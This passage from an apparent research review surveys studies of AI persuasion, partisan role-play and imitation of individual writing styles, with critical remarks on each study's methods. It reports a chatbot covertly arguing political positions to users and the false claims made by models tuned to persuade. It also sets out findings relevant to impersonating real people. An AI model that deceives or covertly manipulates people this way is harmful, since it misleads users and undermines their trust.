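| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% (not significant) |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% (not significant) |

An increase of 81.2% turns even odds into 1.812 to 1. In debates where one of the two was more persuasive, the personalised GPT-4 therefore came out ahead 64.4% of the time:

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 26% to 161%. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had been defending. Part of personalised GPT-4's lead may therefore come from avoiding this backlash. On the topics people felt most strongly about, even the personalised version had no significant advantage.

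Six facts about the reader helped much more here than personalisation did in the larger experiments, where it added less than half a point. Chance may explain part of the difference, because only 150 debates had a personalised GPT-4, and its lead over the ordinary version was only just significant (P = 0.04). The format may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write just one or two sentences at each stage, which leaves room for very few arguments, and knowing the reader is more useful when a debater can make only a few. They guess that personal information changed which issues GPT-4 raised, since its style stayed the same.

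About three in four participants who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. People who believed they were debating an AI moved further towards their opponent's position than people who thought they were debating a human, although the experiment can't show whether the belief caused the movement. They may have found it easier to concede to an AI, or they may have guessed that their opponent was an AI because the arguments were good.

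### What makes a conversation persuasive

The *Levers* experiments tested conversation on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. Some participants read a 200-word message instead. With GPT-4o, the message moved attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.94 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.60. A month after talking to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the change remained.

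Argyle and colleagues should have been able to detect gains of around 3 points, so low statistical power doesn't explain why they found none. A more likely reason is that their conversations lasted no more than a few minutes. They had also prompted GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which may have made it less persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight persuasion strategies. Asking the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, at 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some strategies from psychology did worse than the plain instruction, including reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", a long, sympathetic exchange of experiences that human campaigners use to change minds.

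The researchers also trained models to persuade. In one method, they fine-tuned a model on 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. Another method used a reward model, a second model trained here to score replies by how much they would change the listener's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

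| Change | Persuasion, in points | Share of claims that were accurate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of an older version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Reward model (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Prompt for facts and evidence | +2.29 | −10 to −16 (GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.59 | mixed |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

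The first row compares two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released about seven months apart. They are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them presumably comes from OpenAI's further training. That difference is larger than the 3.19 points that the researchers predict a model would gain from a hundred times more computing power.

With all the successful methods, the models made more factual claims. The researchers counted 466,769 claims in about 91,000 conversations and had GPT-4o and professional fact-checkers assess them. Across strategies, each extra claim per conversation was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and for 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves.

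Most claims were accurate (81%), but efforts to increase persuasion made them less accurate. When every factor was set to be as persuasive as possible, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were false or misleading. An average persuasive conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were false or misleading.

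The errors seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason people are persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. People who want a persuasive chatbot therefore don't need to make it lie, but they may have little reason to prevent it from making false claims.

### Models against expert persuaders

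If the volume of information matters most, a model should beat people who argue well but type slowly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against increasingly skilled human opponents. Participants discussed British policies in text chats and did not learn whether they were talking to a person or a model. The researchers told the models to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best before.

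| Persuader | Attitude change, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The human debaters had several advantages. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

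The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, close to the debaters' averages of 54 words and 95 seconds. Without those limits, it averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. The limited AI also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Because the researchers changed length and speed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. But once they adjusted for the number of claims in a conversation, human and AI persuaders no longer differed significantly.

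Participants were poor judges of the accuracy of what they were told. Whether they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

The advantage extended to small amounts of real money. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, participants gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional fundraisers, from a company that had raised money for the same charity for years, increased donations by about 7 pence. The model again relied on information, here about what a donation achieves.

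These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About 4.5 months after the fundraising conversations, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on whether people made a new donation.

### Persuasion in everyday use

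In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began covertly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The researchers had instructed it to take the side opposite the user's, and to raise the subject briefly, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted.

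Another group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The table shows how far each approach moved people in the intended direction.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 (not significant) | 21 |

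Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. The researchers had chosen it because it connects with everyday topics like jobs and money, and halfway through the study they added features that encouraged users to talk about economics. The chatbot still raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it.

But the rarity of the argument can't fully explain the small effect. Among people who did hear it, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. Users whose interests gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those whose interests gave it few, but were no more persuaded. The passages that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. A sentence or two in passing leaves little room for evidence, and users had no particular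 reason to raise objections for the chatbot to answer.

The comparison favours the open conversation because Velez and colleagues measured its effect immediately, whereas many of the covert mentions were days or weeks old by the final survey. The estimated covert effect was larger, at 0.14 standard deviations, for people who had given the chatbot an opening within the previous 24 hours. The open conversation's 21-point effect would probably shrink over time too, given how much the effects faded in the contest with expert persuaders. Velez and colleagues did not measure this because they cancelled their planned follow-up after finding such a small covert effect.

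Compared with people who had the unmodified chatbot, users of the modified one were slightly more likely to say that it seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that made its chatbot argue harder would presumably persuade more people but also drive more users away.

### Persuading without an identity

Like the fixed messages, these conversations persuaded through relevant claims, not by posing as someone else. Even skill at tailoring is no evidence of skill at impersonation, because tailoring depends on facts about the reader, while impersonation depends on facts about the person being imitated.

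Making a model seem more human can make it less persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to short, slow replies, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of its arguments fell by about 12 points, and it changed their attitudes by 4.2 points less. Someone using a model to pose as a politician in a text chat would face the same trade-off, because few politicians can send 300 words of statistics within a second. But the restricted model was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so the impersonator would lose only the model's advantage over the best humans.

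The persuaders in that study were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a model's advantage over strangers may not hold against someone the listener already knows and trusts. An impersonator would try to exploit that trust by posing as someone the listener knows. That depends on the listener believing the claimed identity, which more facts and faster replies would do little to establish.

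## Writing as a supporter of a party

To write as a typical supporter of a party, a model has to take the positions that person would take and defend them in the moral terms they would use. If it writes in the voices of many supporters, as in a batch of letters from invented constituents, it also has to reproduce the disagreements among them. For example, Democrats hold different views on gun rights, so a hundred letters from Democrats would look odd if they all expressed the same one.

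Herbold and colleagues cite three works on political identity and bias, whose findings are mixed. One found that models imitate the moral language of liberals and conservatives. Another found that models match the opinions of real groups poorly, even when told which group to imitate. The third found that GPT-4 was no more persuasive overall when it played a partisan.

### Moral vocabulary

Moral foundations theory, from social psychology, holds that people's moral judgements rest on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. It also holds that American liberals argue mainly from care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five. Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, tested whether language models reproduce this difference.

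Simmons took 3,000 short descriptions of situations and actions and had four models explain, as a liberal or as a conservative, why each was moral or immoral. The models were Meta's OPT-30B and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. Every scenario appeared with both identities and both verdicts, which made 12,000 prompts. Software then counted the moral words in each reply of about 50 words, using three published word lists:

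share for a foundation = words linked to that foundation / words linked to any foundation

If 60% of the moral words concern care in the liberal version and 40% in the conservative one, the effect is 20 percentage points. Measuring five foundations across four models with three word lists gives 60 such effects. Of these, 49 went in the direction the theory predicts, and the other 11 were all smaller than one percentage point.

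Larger OPT models tended to imitate better (a correlation of 0.69), but the trend was much weaker among the GPT-3 models (0.23). Both correlations are based on a handful of models. The GPT-3.5 models showed the largest effects although they were no bigger than the largest GPT-3 model, so training evidently matters too.

This is decent evidence that a one-word identity shifts a model's moral vocabulary in the right direction. It is weaker evidence that the model imitates well. Simmons checked the direction of each difference but did not compare its size with the difference between real liberals and conservatives, so a crude caricature would pass. The word counts also combine virtues with vices, so a text that praises obedience can score the same on authority as one that complains of rebellion.

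Models with no assigned identity lean towards the liberal pattern. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on average, models judged violations of care and fairness more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. A model therefore probably has to depart further from its default judgments to write as a conservative than as a liberal.

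### Positions and the spread of opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave to every answer and compared this distribution with the poll answers of 60 groups of Americans.

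Their measure of agreement depends on how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

alignment = 1 − average number of steps moved / (number of options − 1)

Suppose a question has four options, a group splits evenly between the first two, and the model always picks the first. Half of the model's answers would have to move one step to match the group's, an average of 0.5 steps, so alignment is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The measure is fairly lenient, since the model gets this score despite missing the group's disagreement entirely.

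Even so, every model was further from the American public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. For most models, the gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

OpenAI's most recent model in the study, text-davinci-003, scored 0.66 for very conservative people and 0.71 for very liberal ones. An earlier OpenAI model without training on human feedback scored about 0.77 for both. The newer model typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single answer, including approval of Joe Biden. On contentious topics, it tended to give the most common answer among liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature.

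They then tried to get the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups would. They indicated the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short self-description or an instruction to pretend to be a member, and counted only the method that worked best on each question. Although this scoring favours the models, most of them improved only modestly. The improvement was also similar across groups, so the groups that a model had represented badly at the start were still represented worse than the others.

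### What newer models do

These models date from 2022 or earlier, and their successors respond more strongly to political cues. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models on 30 highly partisan Pew questions. The answers changed little when the person asking was introduced as a student, a retiree or an ordinary American, but much more in response to a partisan cue. This shows that the answers are easy to shift, although adapting to the person asking is different from playing a partisan.

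Most models still lean left of centre by default. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' hypothetical votes on US bills with legislators' votes and placed most models to the left of the typical Republican, with GPT 5.4 among the more conservative models. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), the lean persisted when models played individual members. It affected the predicted votes and how well the models kept to a member's position when the researchers changed the debate. Smaller models in particular may do better if they reason in open text before choosing an answer.

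A bigger problem may be exaggeration. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models, including GPT-4, to place the two main US parties on ten policy scales. They compared these placements with where the parties' supporters had put themselves, and with where survey respondents had put the parties. They described the exaggeration with a number, γ:

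predicted Republican average = actual Republican average + γ × (actual Republican average − actual Democratic average)

If γ is 0, the prediction is exact. The survey respondents had an average γ of 0.44, GPT-4 had 0.89, and GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini both had 1.66. If Republicans averaged 5 on a scale and Democrats 4, people would typically put Republicans at 5.44 and GPT-4 would put them at 5.89. γ varied widely between questions.

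Some of this exaggeration may not be error, because a party's official position can be more extreme than its supporters' views. But that can't explain why the models exaggerated more than the human respondents, who answered the same question about the parties. Asking the model for reasons, or warning it about stereotyping, reduced the exaggeration in most cases. On a related measure of stereotyping, GPT-4's score on the policy questions fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, compared with 18 for the supporters' own answers.

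*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) found a similar problem when a model played individual voters. The researchers turned real respondents' answers to the 2020 American National Election Studies survey into descriptions, then had models answer questions as those people. Their main results are for GPT-4o mini, with consistent results reported for GPT-5.4 mini and models from Google and Mistral.

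People taking the survey rate each party from 0 to 100. The gap between the ratings of a person's own party and the other party was 15 points wider for the simulated voters than for the people they represented. Simulated Democrats and Republicans almost uniformly described members of the other party as hypocritical, selfish and mean.

Michailidis and colleagues then removed political details from the descriptions, keeping others such as ideology, age and the issues each person thought most important. Removing only the list of people and groups the voter loved or hated made the party ratings agree with the survey. The judgements of opponents' character stayed just as harsh until they also removed the voter's party, but by then the party ratings showed less hostility than the real ones, so no version of the description produced results that matched all the evidence about real voters.

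Converting survey answers into descriptions probably causes part of the problem. A respondent who rated scientists at 90 was described as someone who loves scientists, whether or not they ever think about them. Michailidis and colleagues suspect that a model treats every statement in the description as an instruction, while a real voter cares about a few issues and ignores the rest. Adding a love or hatred of soccer to the description did not reduce the partisanship. Michailidis and colleagues suggest building descriptions from interviews instead, since people in an interview mostly bring up what matters to them.

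The older models moved too little towards the views of the group they were assigned, and the newer ones often move too far. The studies aren't directly comparable, because Santurkar and colleagues gave a model one fact about a group, while Michailidis and colleagues provided a whole political profile. Still, adding political detail to the prompt clearly doesn't guarantee a more realistic imitation of a partisan.

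### GPT-4 against political consultants

A language model that plays a partisan imperfectly might still persuade people. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested this on 4,955 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. The experiment covered vaccine mandates, deportation of illegal immigrants and whether US elections are rigged, with messages on both sides of each issue.

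GPT-4 wrote some messages without a role and others as a partisan Democrat or Republican. When playing a partisan, it had to adopt the party's language and beliefs but avoid any words that would reveal the party. The roles were based on the idea that people listen more to those who resemble them, and that an argument works better when it appeals to the reader's own values. For comparison, eight professional political consultants wrote 18 messages from the same basic request that GPT-4 received without a role.

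Each participant either read one message on every issue, always from the same kind of author, or answered the questions without reading any messages. The table shows differences in attitude change, in points. "Own-party role" means that GPT-4 wrote as a supporter of the reader's party. Asterisks mark differences that remain significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

| Message | Own-party role vs no role | Own-party role vs consultants | No role vs consultants |
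|---|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | +2.55 | +6.69* | +4.14* |
| Deportations are a good solution | +1.48 | +4.88* | +3.39 |
| Vaccine mandates are a bad response | −0.33 | +5.94* | +6.27* |
| Elections are not rigged | −2.44 | −1.58 | +0.86 |
| Deportations are a bad solution | −1.06 | −1.13 | −0.07 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | −0.34 | +1.15 | +1.49 |

Role-play gave no significant advantage overall. Its average effect was +1.23 points for messages in favour of a statement and −1.28 for messages against one. On average, it also made little difference whether GPT-4 wrote as a supporter of the reader's party or of the other one, except on two issues. Writing as a supporter of the reader's own party worked better by 4.26 points for the claim that elections are rigged, and by 3.69 points for the case against vaccine mandates.

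GPT-4 did about as well as the consultants on the three left-leaning messages and better on the three right-leaning ones. All eight consultants were Democrats, because Hackenburg and colleagues had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants' right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones (184 words against 188), so they don't seem to have put in less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. GPT-4 therefore matched them on the positions they presumably knew best, but it is unclear how it would compare with conservative consultants on right-leaning positions.

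The format may also have held the consultants back. They normally write slogans, speeches or debate rebuttals, often in teams and over weeks, but here they each wrote texts of under 200 words.

### Whether readers noticed the role

After each message, readers guessed whether the author was a strong or moderate Democrat, a strong or moderate Republican, an independent, or "other". They identified the intended party 46% of the time. Random guessing would succeed a third of the time, because two of the six answers counted as correct for each party.

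A comparison with GPT-4's ordinary messages is more informative than one with random guessing. The supplement to *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* gives the figures:

| Author | Readers who guessed a Democrat | Readers who guessed a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a Democrat | 51.1% | not reported |
| GPT-4 as a Republican | not reported | 41.6% |
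| GPT-4 without a role | 44.8% | 35.4% |
| Consultants | 40.6% | 42.4% |

Giving GPT-4 a party role raised the share of readers who guessed the intended party by only about 6 percentage points. Readers took the consultants for Republicans slightly more often than they took GPT-4 for a Republican when it played that role, although all the consultants were Democrats.

The design made it difficult to recognise which party GPT-4 was playing. GPT-4 had to hide its party, and in each role it argued all six positions, half of which its party usually opposes. A reader who sees a case for deportations will reasonably guess that a Republican wrote it, even if GPT-4 was playing a Democrat. The 46% is therefore weak evidence of how recognisable GPT-4 would be as a Republican who argues for Republican policies.

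Writing as a Democrat may also have made GPT-4's messages slightly less likely to be taken for AI writing. Readers attributed 18.8% of its messages in that role to an AI, compared with 25.3% of its messages as a Republican and 27.1% of its messages without a role. They also mistakenly attributed 25.0% of the human consultants' messages to an AI.

### Why the role made little difference

Hackenburg and colleagues offer two explanations, both drawing on work by Santurkar and colleagues. GPT-4 may have had a poor grasp of what party supporters believe, or its training on human feedback may have reduced each party's range of views to one typical view, so that it played partisans as off-putting stereotypes.

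They cite the 46% as evidence of poor knowledge, but it is weak evidence given how the experiment worked. The evidence from Santurkar and colleagues concerns older models. When Jeoung and colleagues tested GPT-4, it placed the parties in line with the real differences between their supporters but exaggerated those differences. GPT-4 could therefore identify where the parties stand, though it could still have missed finer points, such as which arguments Republicans use against vaccine mandates.

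The exaggeration fits the stereotype explanation better than the poor-knowledge one. But a stereotyped Republican should be easy to recognise, and most readers didn't recognise GPT-4's, which may be evidence of poor knowledge instead. Each explanation could hold on different issues, but the overall recognition rate isn't enough to establish that.

Collapse also differs from exaggeration. A model that always gives a group's most common opinion loses the group's variety, but that opinion should suit most of its members. Each participant read only one message per issue, so they could not have noticed that GPT-4 gave all its Republicans similar opinions. But a single message could put off a reader if it was more extreme than their own view, and Jeoung and colleagues measured this kind of error.

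The simplest explanation may be that the role changed the messages too little. If readers barely noticed which party the author belonged to, they had little reason to see the author as a fellow supporter. A model that openly named its party might well be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that party cues are known to persuade and that real influence campaigns may use them. Their result applies to partisans who conceal their party, and someone posing as a party supporter would have no reason to conceal it.

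### Training on parliamentary speeches

If a model knows too little about how a party talks, training it on the party's own words should help. In *ParliaBench*, Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025) fine-tuned five small open models on speeches from the UK Parliament. Their collection has 447,778 speeches from 2015 to 2022, by 1,901 speakers from 11 parties and other groups such as the bishops in the House of Lords. They compared 27,560 speeches the models wrote before and after this training.

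To score party alignment, they used software that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar content get similar numbers. They averaged the embeddings of each party's real speeches and measured how close a generated speech came to the average of its assigned party, on a scale from 0 to 1. A related score first finds the political orientation whose average is closest to the speech, from far left (−6) to far right (+6), and then applies a penalty for the distance from the expected one:

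spectrum score = similarity to the closest orientation × (1 − distance / 12)

A speech with a similarity of 0.6 that lands 4 points from where it should be scores 0.6 × (1 − 4/12), or 0.4.

For authenticity, a small AI model called Flow-Judge rated from 1 to 10 how much each speech sounded like real Westminster debate.

| Model | Party alignment, before and after | Authenticity, before and after |
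|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 → 0.58 | 4.4 → 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.54 → 0.59 | 3.8 → 4.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.52 → 0.51 | 4.2 → 4.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.56 → 0.57 | 6.6 → 5.7 |
| Yi 6B | 0.42 → 0.58 | 3.0 → 6.1 |

Fine-tuning improved party alignment in four of the five models and the spectrum score in all of them. Yi, which started furthest behind, gained the most. Authenticity rose in three models and fell in two.

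The alignment scores are hard to interpret because Koniaris and colleagues report them only for generated speeches, so we can't tell whether a genuine Labour speech would score 0.6 or 0.9. Embeddings also reflect subject matter and parliamentary phrasing, so a model can move closer to a party's average by learning to say "my right hon. Friend". Koniaris and colleagues attribute high alignment mainly to plentiful data and a coherent ideology, but the fine-tuned models averaged higher for the bishops (0.60), who gave 1,150 speeches, than for the Conservatives (0.55), who gave more than half of the speeches.

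The authenticity scores are less reliable. Flow-Judge has 3.8 billion parameters, fewer than any of the models it rated, and no people checked its ratings. It gave its highest average score to Qwen2 before fine-tuning. Yet the top-scoring speech from that version, as printed by Koniaris and colleagues, begins with an introduction to an example of how to write such a speech and ends with praise for its own centre-right stance, which any human reader would notice at once. The fine-tuned speeches they print sound far more like Hansard, the official record of Parliament, which suggests that training helped more than Flow-Judge's mixed ratings imply.

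A speech can sound right and still contain factual errors. In one speech set in 2018, the fine-tuned Mistral model marks 70 years since the atomic bombing of Japan, which happened in 1945, 73 years earlier. Koniaris and colleagues did not check facts or the structure of arguments.

Newer commercial models have a similar weakness when they give political reasons. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the official justification for each. An AI judge scored how closely the results matched the real documents, and gave two GPT-5 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 more than 4.6 out of 5. The models did well on routine bills, such as those that put EU directives into national law, but on bills with a particular political background they gave plausible reasons that had no basis in the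 official justification. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to choose the right kinds of argument but include wrong dates or invented article numbers. Such mistakes would be more damaging to someone posing as a minister than to someone posing as an ordinary party supporter, because real supporters may well get the details of a bill wrong too.

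## Imitating one author's writing style

When someone impersonates a real person rather than an invented party supporter, friends, colleagues or investigators can compare the message with ones that person actually wrote. To pass that comparison, an imitation has to reproduce the author's style, which in this research means the language habits that recur in a person's texts whatever the subject.

Many of these habits are countable. Researchers measure how often someone uses function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but"), which punctuation marks they favour, how long their sentences are and how varied their vocabulary is. Khan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles*, add dialect, emojis, capital letters and white space. A simple measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio:

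type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

People differ a good deal on such measures. The 50 bloggers studied in *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) averaged from 8.4 to 24.1 words per sentence, and their type-token ratios ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. In a 200-word text, those ratios would mean 76 and 142 different words.

A writing style combines many small preferences like these, and even forensic linguists find it hard to describe one in full. Researchers therefore often use software that learns about style from examples. One such program, LUAR, turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Its developers trained it on Reddit posts so that texts by the same person would get similar embeddings.

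The main difficulty is separating style from subject matter. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, express the problem as a formula, which can be simplified to:

P(text | author) = sum over all contents of P(content | author) × P(text | content, author)

Attribution software works only from finished texts, which mix an author's style with the subjects the author tends to write about. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026), models wrote abstracts of scientific papers with no information about the author, and attribution software still picked the right author much more often than chance. A high attribution score is therefore weak evidence of imitation unless we know how the same model scores without seeing the author's writing.

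### Famous and ordinary authors

A model may have learned a famous author's style in training, but to imitate an ordinary person, it has to work from samples the user supplies. Khan and colleagues found that models could often emulate styles that were well represented in their training data but struggled to imitate an unknown writer from a few hundred words. GPT-3.5 did worse at this than earlier models, so a model that is better overall isn't necessarily better at imitation.

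Gupta and Ishihara (2026) point out in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* that many earlier studies chose canonical authors, politicians, celebrities or fictional characters. Herbold and colleagues also imitated public figures, but the work they cite for style is about ordinary bloggers. Its results could understate how well a model can imitate a politician, though they are a better guide to the risk for people who aren't public figures.

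### The study of 100 bloggers

For that work, Bhandarkar and colleagues picked 100 authors at random from a large collection of blogs. Each had written at least 100 posts of 500 words or more. The researchers set aside ten posts per author as examples and trained five attribution programs on another 90. Two programs relied on lists of features, such as punctuation or psychological categories of words. One used three-character sequences, and two were built on language models.

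Each of the 12 text generators, which ranged from GPT-4 to open models with 7 billion parameters, then received the first 50 or 300 words of an example post and had to continue it for about 500 words. Some prompts contained only a request for a seamless continuation, while others also included an instruction to pay attention to vocabulary, sentence structure, punctuation, idioms and tone.

With 50 words and no extra instructions, GPT-4 did best. In the other three conditions, a small DeepSeek model came first, followed closely by GPT-3 and another open model, INCITE. Most models did better with the longer opening, and most did worse with the extra instructions. The programs were only two-thirds as accurate on the best imitations as on genuine text.

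Bhandarkar and colleagues offer several explanations for why the instructions backfired. A model may already pick up the style from the sample, and a list of features may distract it. The list was also the same for every author, although one blogger may stand out by punctuation and another by vocabulary. Finally, some models may be unable to act on such instructions at all. To check this last possibility, the researchers calculated how far each imitation was from the author's usual habits:

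Z = |value in the imitation − author's average| / author's standard deviation

If an author averages 5 commas per 100 words with a standard deviation of 1, an imitation with 3 commas per 100 words is two standard deviations off, a Z of 2. The models generally stayed within one standard deviation on tone, on how analytical the text sounded and on one measure of vocabulary. They were much further off on other measures of vocabulary, including the type-token ratio, and they copied punctuation poorly.

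The DeepSeek model matched these habits poorly overall, although the attribution programs credited its texts to the imitated author most often. Bhandarkar and colleagues suggest that the model captured aspects of style that they couldn't verify with their test. Subject matter may also explain the result, since every imitation continued one of the author's own posts and presumably stayed on its topic.

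Sawant's experiments show how much an author's own words in the prompt can distort a score. When the prompt contained the first sentence of a real blog post, an AI judge classified half of the resulting texts as ones that could be by the blogger, although the model had no other information about that person. When a neutral summary replaced the sentence, the share fell to 22%.

The comparison with genuine text also favoured the models. The genuine excerpts were only 50 or 300 words long, while the imitations averaged about 400 to 520 words, which gave the programs more text to analyse. Even the two-thirds figure may therefore overstate the models' success. The paper supports the claim that models can pick up some of an author's style from a short sample, but not that they can write convincingly as that author, which Bhandarkar and colleagues do not claim.

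### Different kinds of writing

Wang and colleagues dealt with subject matter more carefully. They collected texts by 400 people: 150 writers of emails from the energy company Enron, 50 journalists, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. GPT-4.1 summarised real texts by these people, and six models wrote new versions from the summaries, producing more than 40,000 texts each. Four of the models did the task twice, once with five samples of the person's writing and once with none, to show what the samples contributed.

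The table gives averages for those four models, in per cent. "Attribution" again counts the software's top five guesses.

| Genre | Attribution, no samples | Attribution, five samples | Verification, no samples | Verification, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86 | 90 | 94 | 96 |
| Email | 28 | 60 | 85 | 96 |
| Forum posts | 19 | 30 | 53 | 61 |
| Blogs | 18 | 40 | 9 | 19 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate people's style in structured formats like news and email but struggle with informal writing. For news, however, giving the model samples of a person's writing added only 2 to 4 points over giving it the topic alone. Samples helped most with email, where they more than doubled the attribution score, perhaps partly because greetings and sign-offs are easy to copy.

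The verification scores have another weakness. The software compared each imitation with the original text whose summary the model had worked from, so the two always shared content. For news and email, shared content alone was nearly enough for a "same author" result. The software still rejected four out of five blog imitations, although they also shared content with the originals, and this is the clearest sign in the study that the models missed something personal in the writing.

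Raising the number of writing samples from two to ten barely changed the scores, so someone who has a victim's whole mailbox may gain little from pasting more of it into a prompt. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse, and for email it cut attribution from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suspect that samples on a single topic show the model too little of the author's range.

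### How a study arrived at 99.9%

Jemama and Kumar appear to contradict all this. They tested five open models on academic essays, with 1,000 authors per condition, and varied how much information they gave each model about the author.

| What the model received | Share of texts matched to the author |
|---|---|
| A statistical profile of the author's style | 3–7% |
| One paragraph | 68–95% |
| Two paragraphs | 91–100% |
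| The first half of the essay | 97–100% |

When given half an essay to continue, three of the five models reached 99.9% or more. The profile's failure fits what Bhandarkar and colleagues found about instructions, since models seem to learn far more from examples of a style than from a description of it.

The results conflict partly because the tasks differed. The essays averaged about 1,560 words, so a model given half of one already had the argument, terminology and tone and only had to continue them. Bhandarkar and colleagues also asked for continuations, but gave the models at most 300 words to work from.

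How each study measured imitation probably matters more. Jemama and Kumar's program was trained on pairs of passages, using the first and last 500 words of a single essay as examples of the same author and pieces of two different essays as examples of different authors. It could therefore tell the pairs apart largely by topic, and a continuation has the right topic by design. The programs that Bhandarkar and colleagues used were trained on the author's other blog posts, so an imitation gained much less by staying on the topic of its example.

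Another result suggests that the program measured more than style. It accepted 99.9% of continuations from the best models but only 97.5% of genuine pairs. If the score reflected only personal style, the models would have matched the authors' style more consistently than the authors' own writing did, which seems unlikely.

Topic can't easily explain the results for one and two paragraphs, because Jemama and Kumar told the models to write about something else. But they did not report how far the new texts moved from the old topic or whether the models reused phrases. Their program was also less reliable on a second, more conversational collection of essays, where it rejected 27% of genuine pairs. The paper reports 94.5% accuracy on that collection, but its counts give about 85%.

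### What the perplexity gap means

Jemama and Kumar calculated perplexity from the probability p that a language model, here GPT-2, gave to each of a text's n words before seeing it:

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

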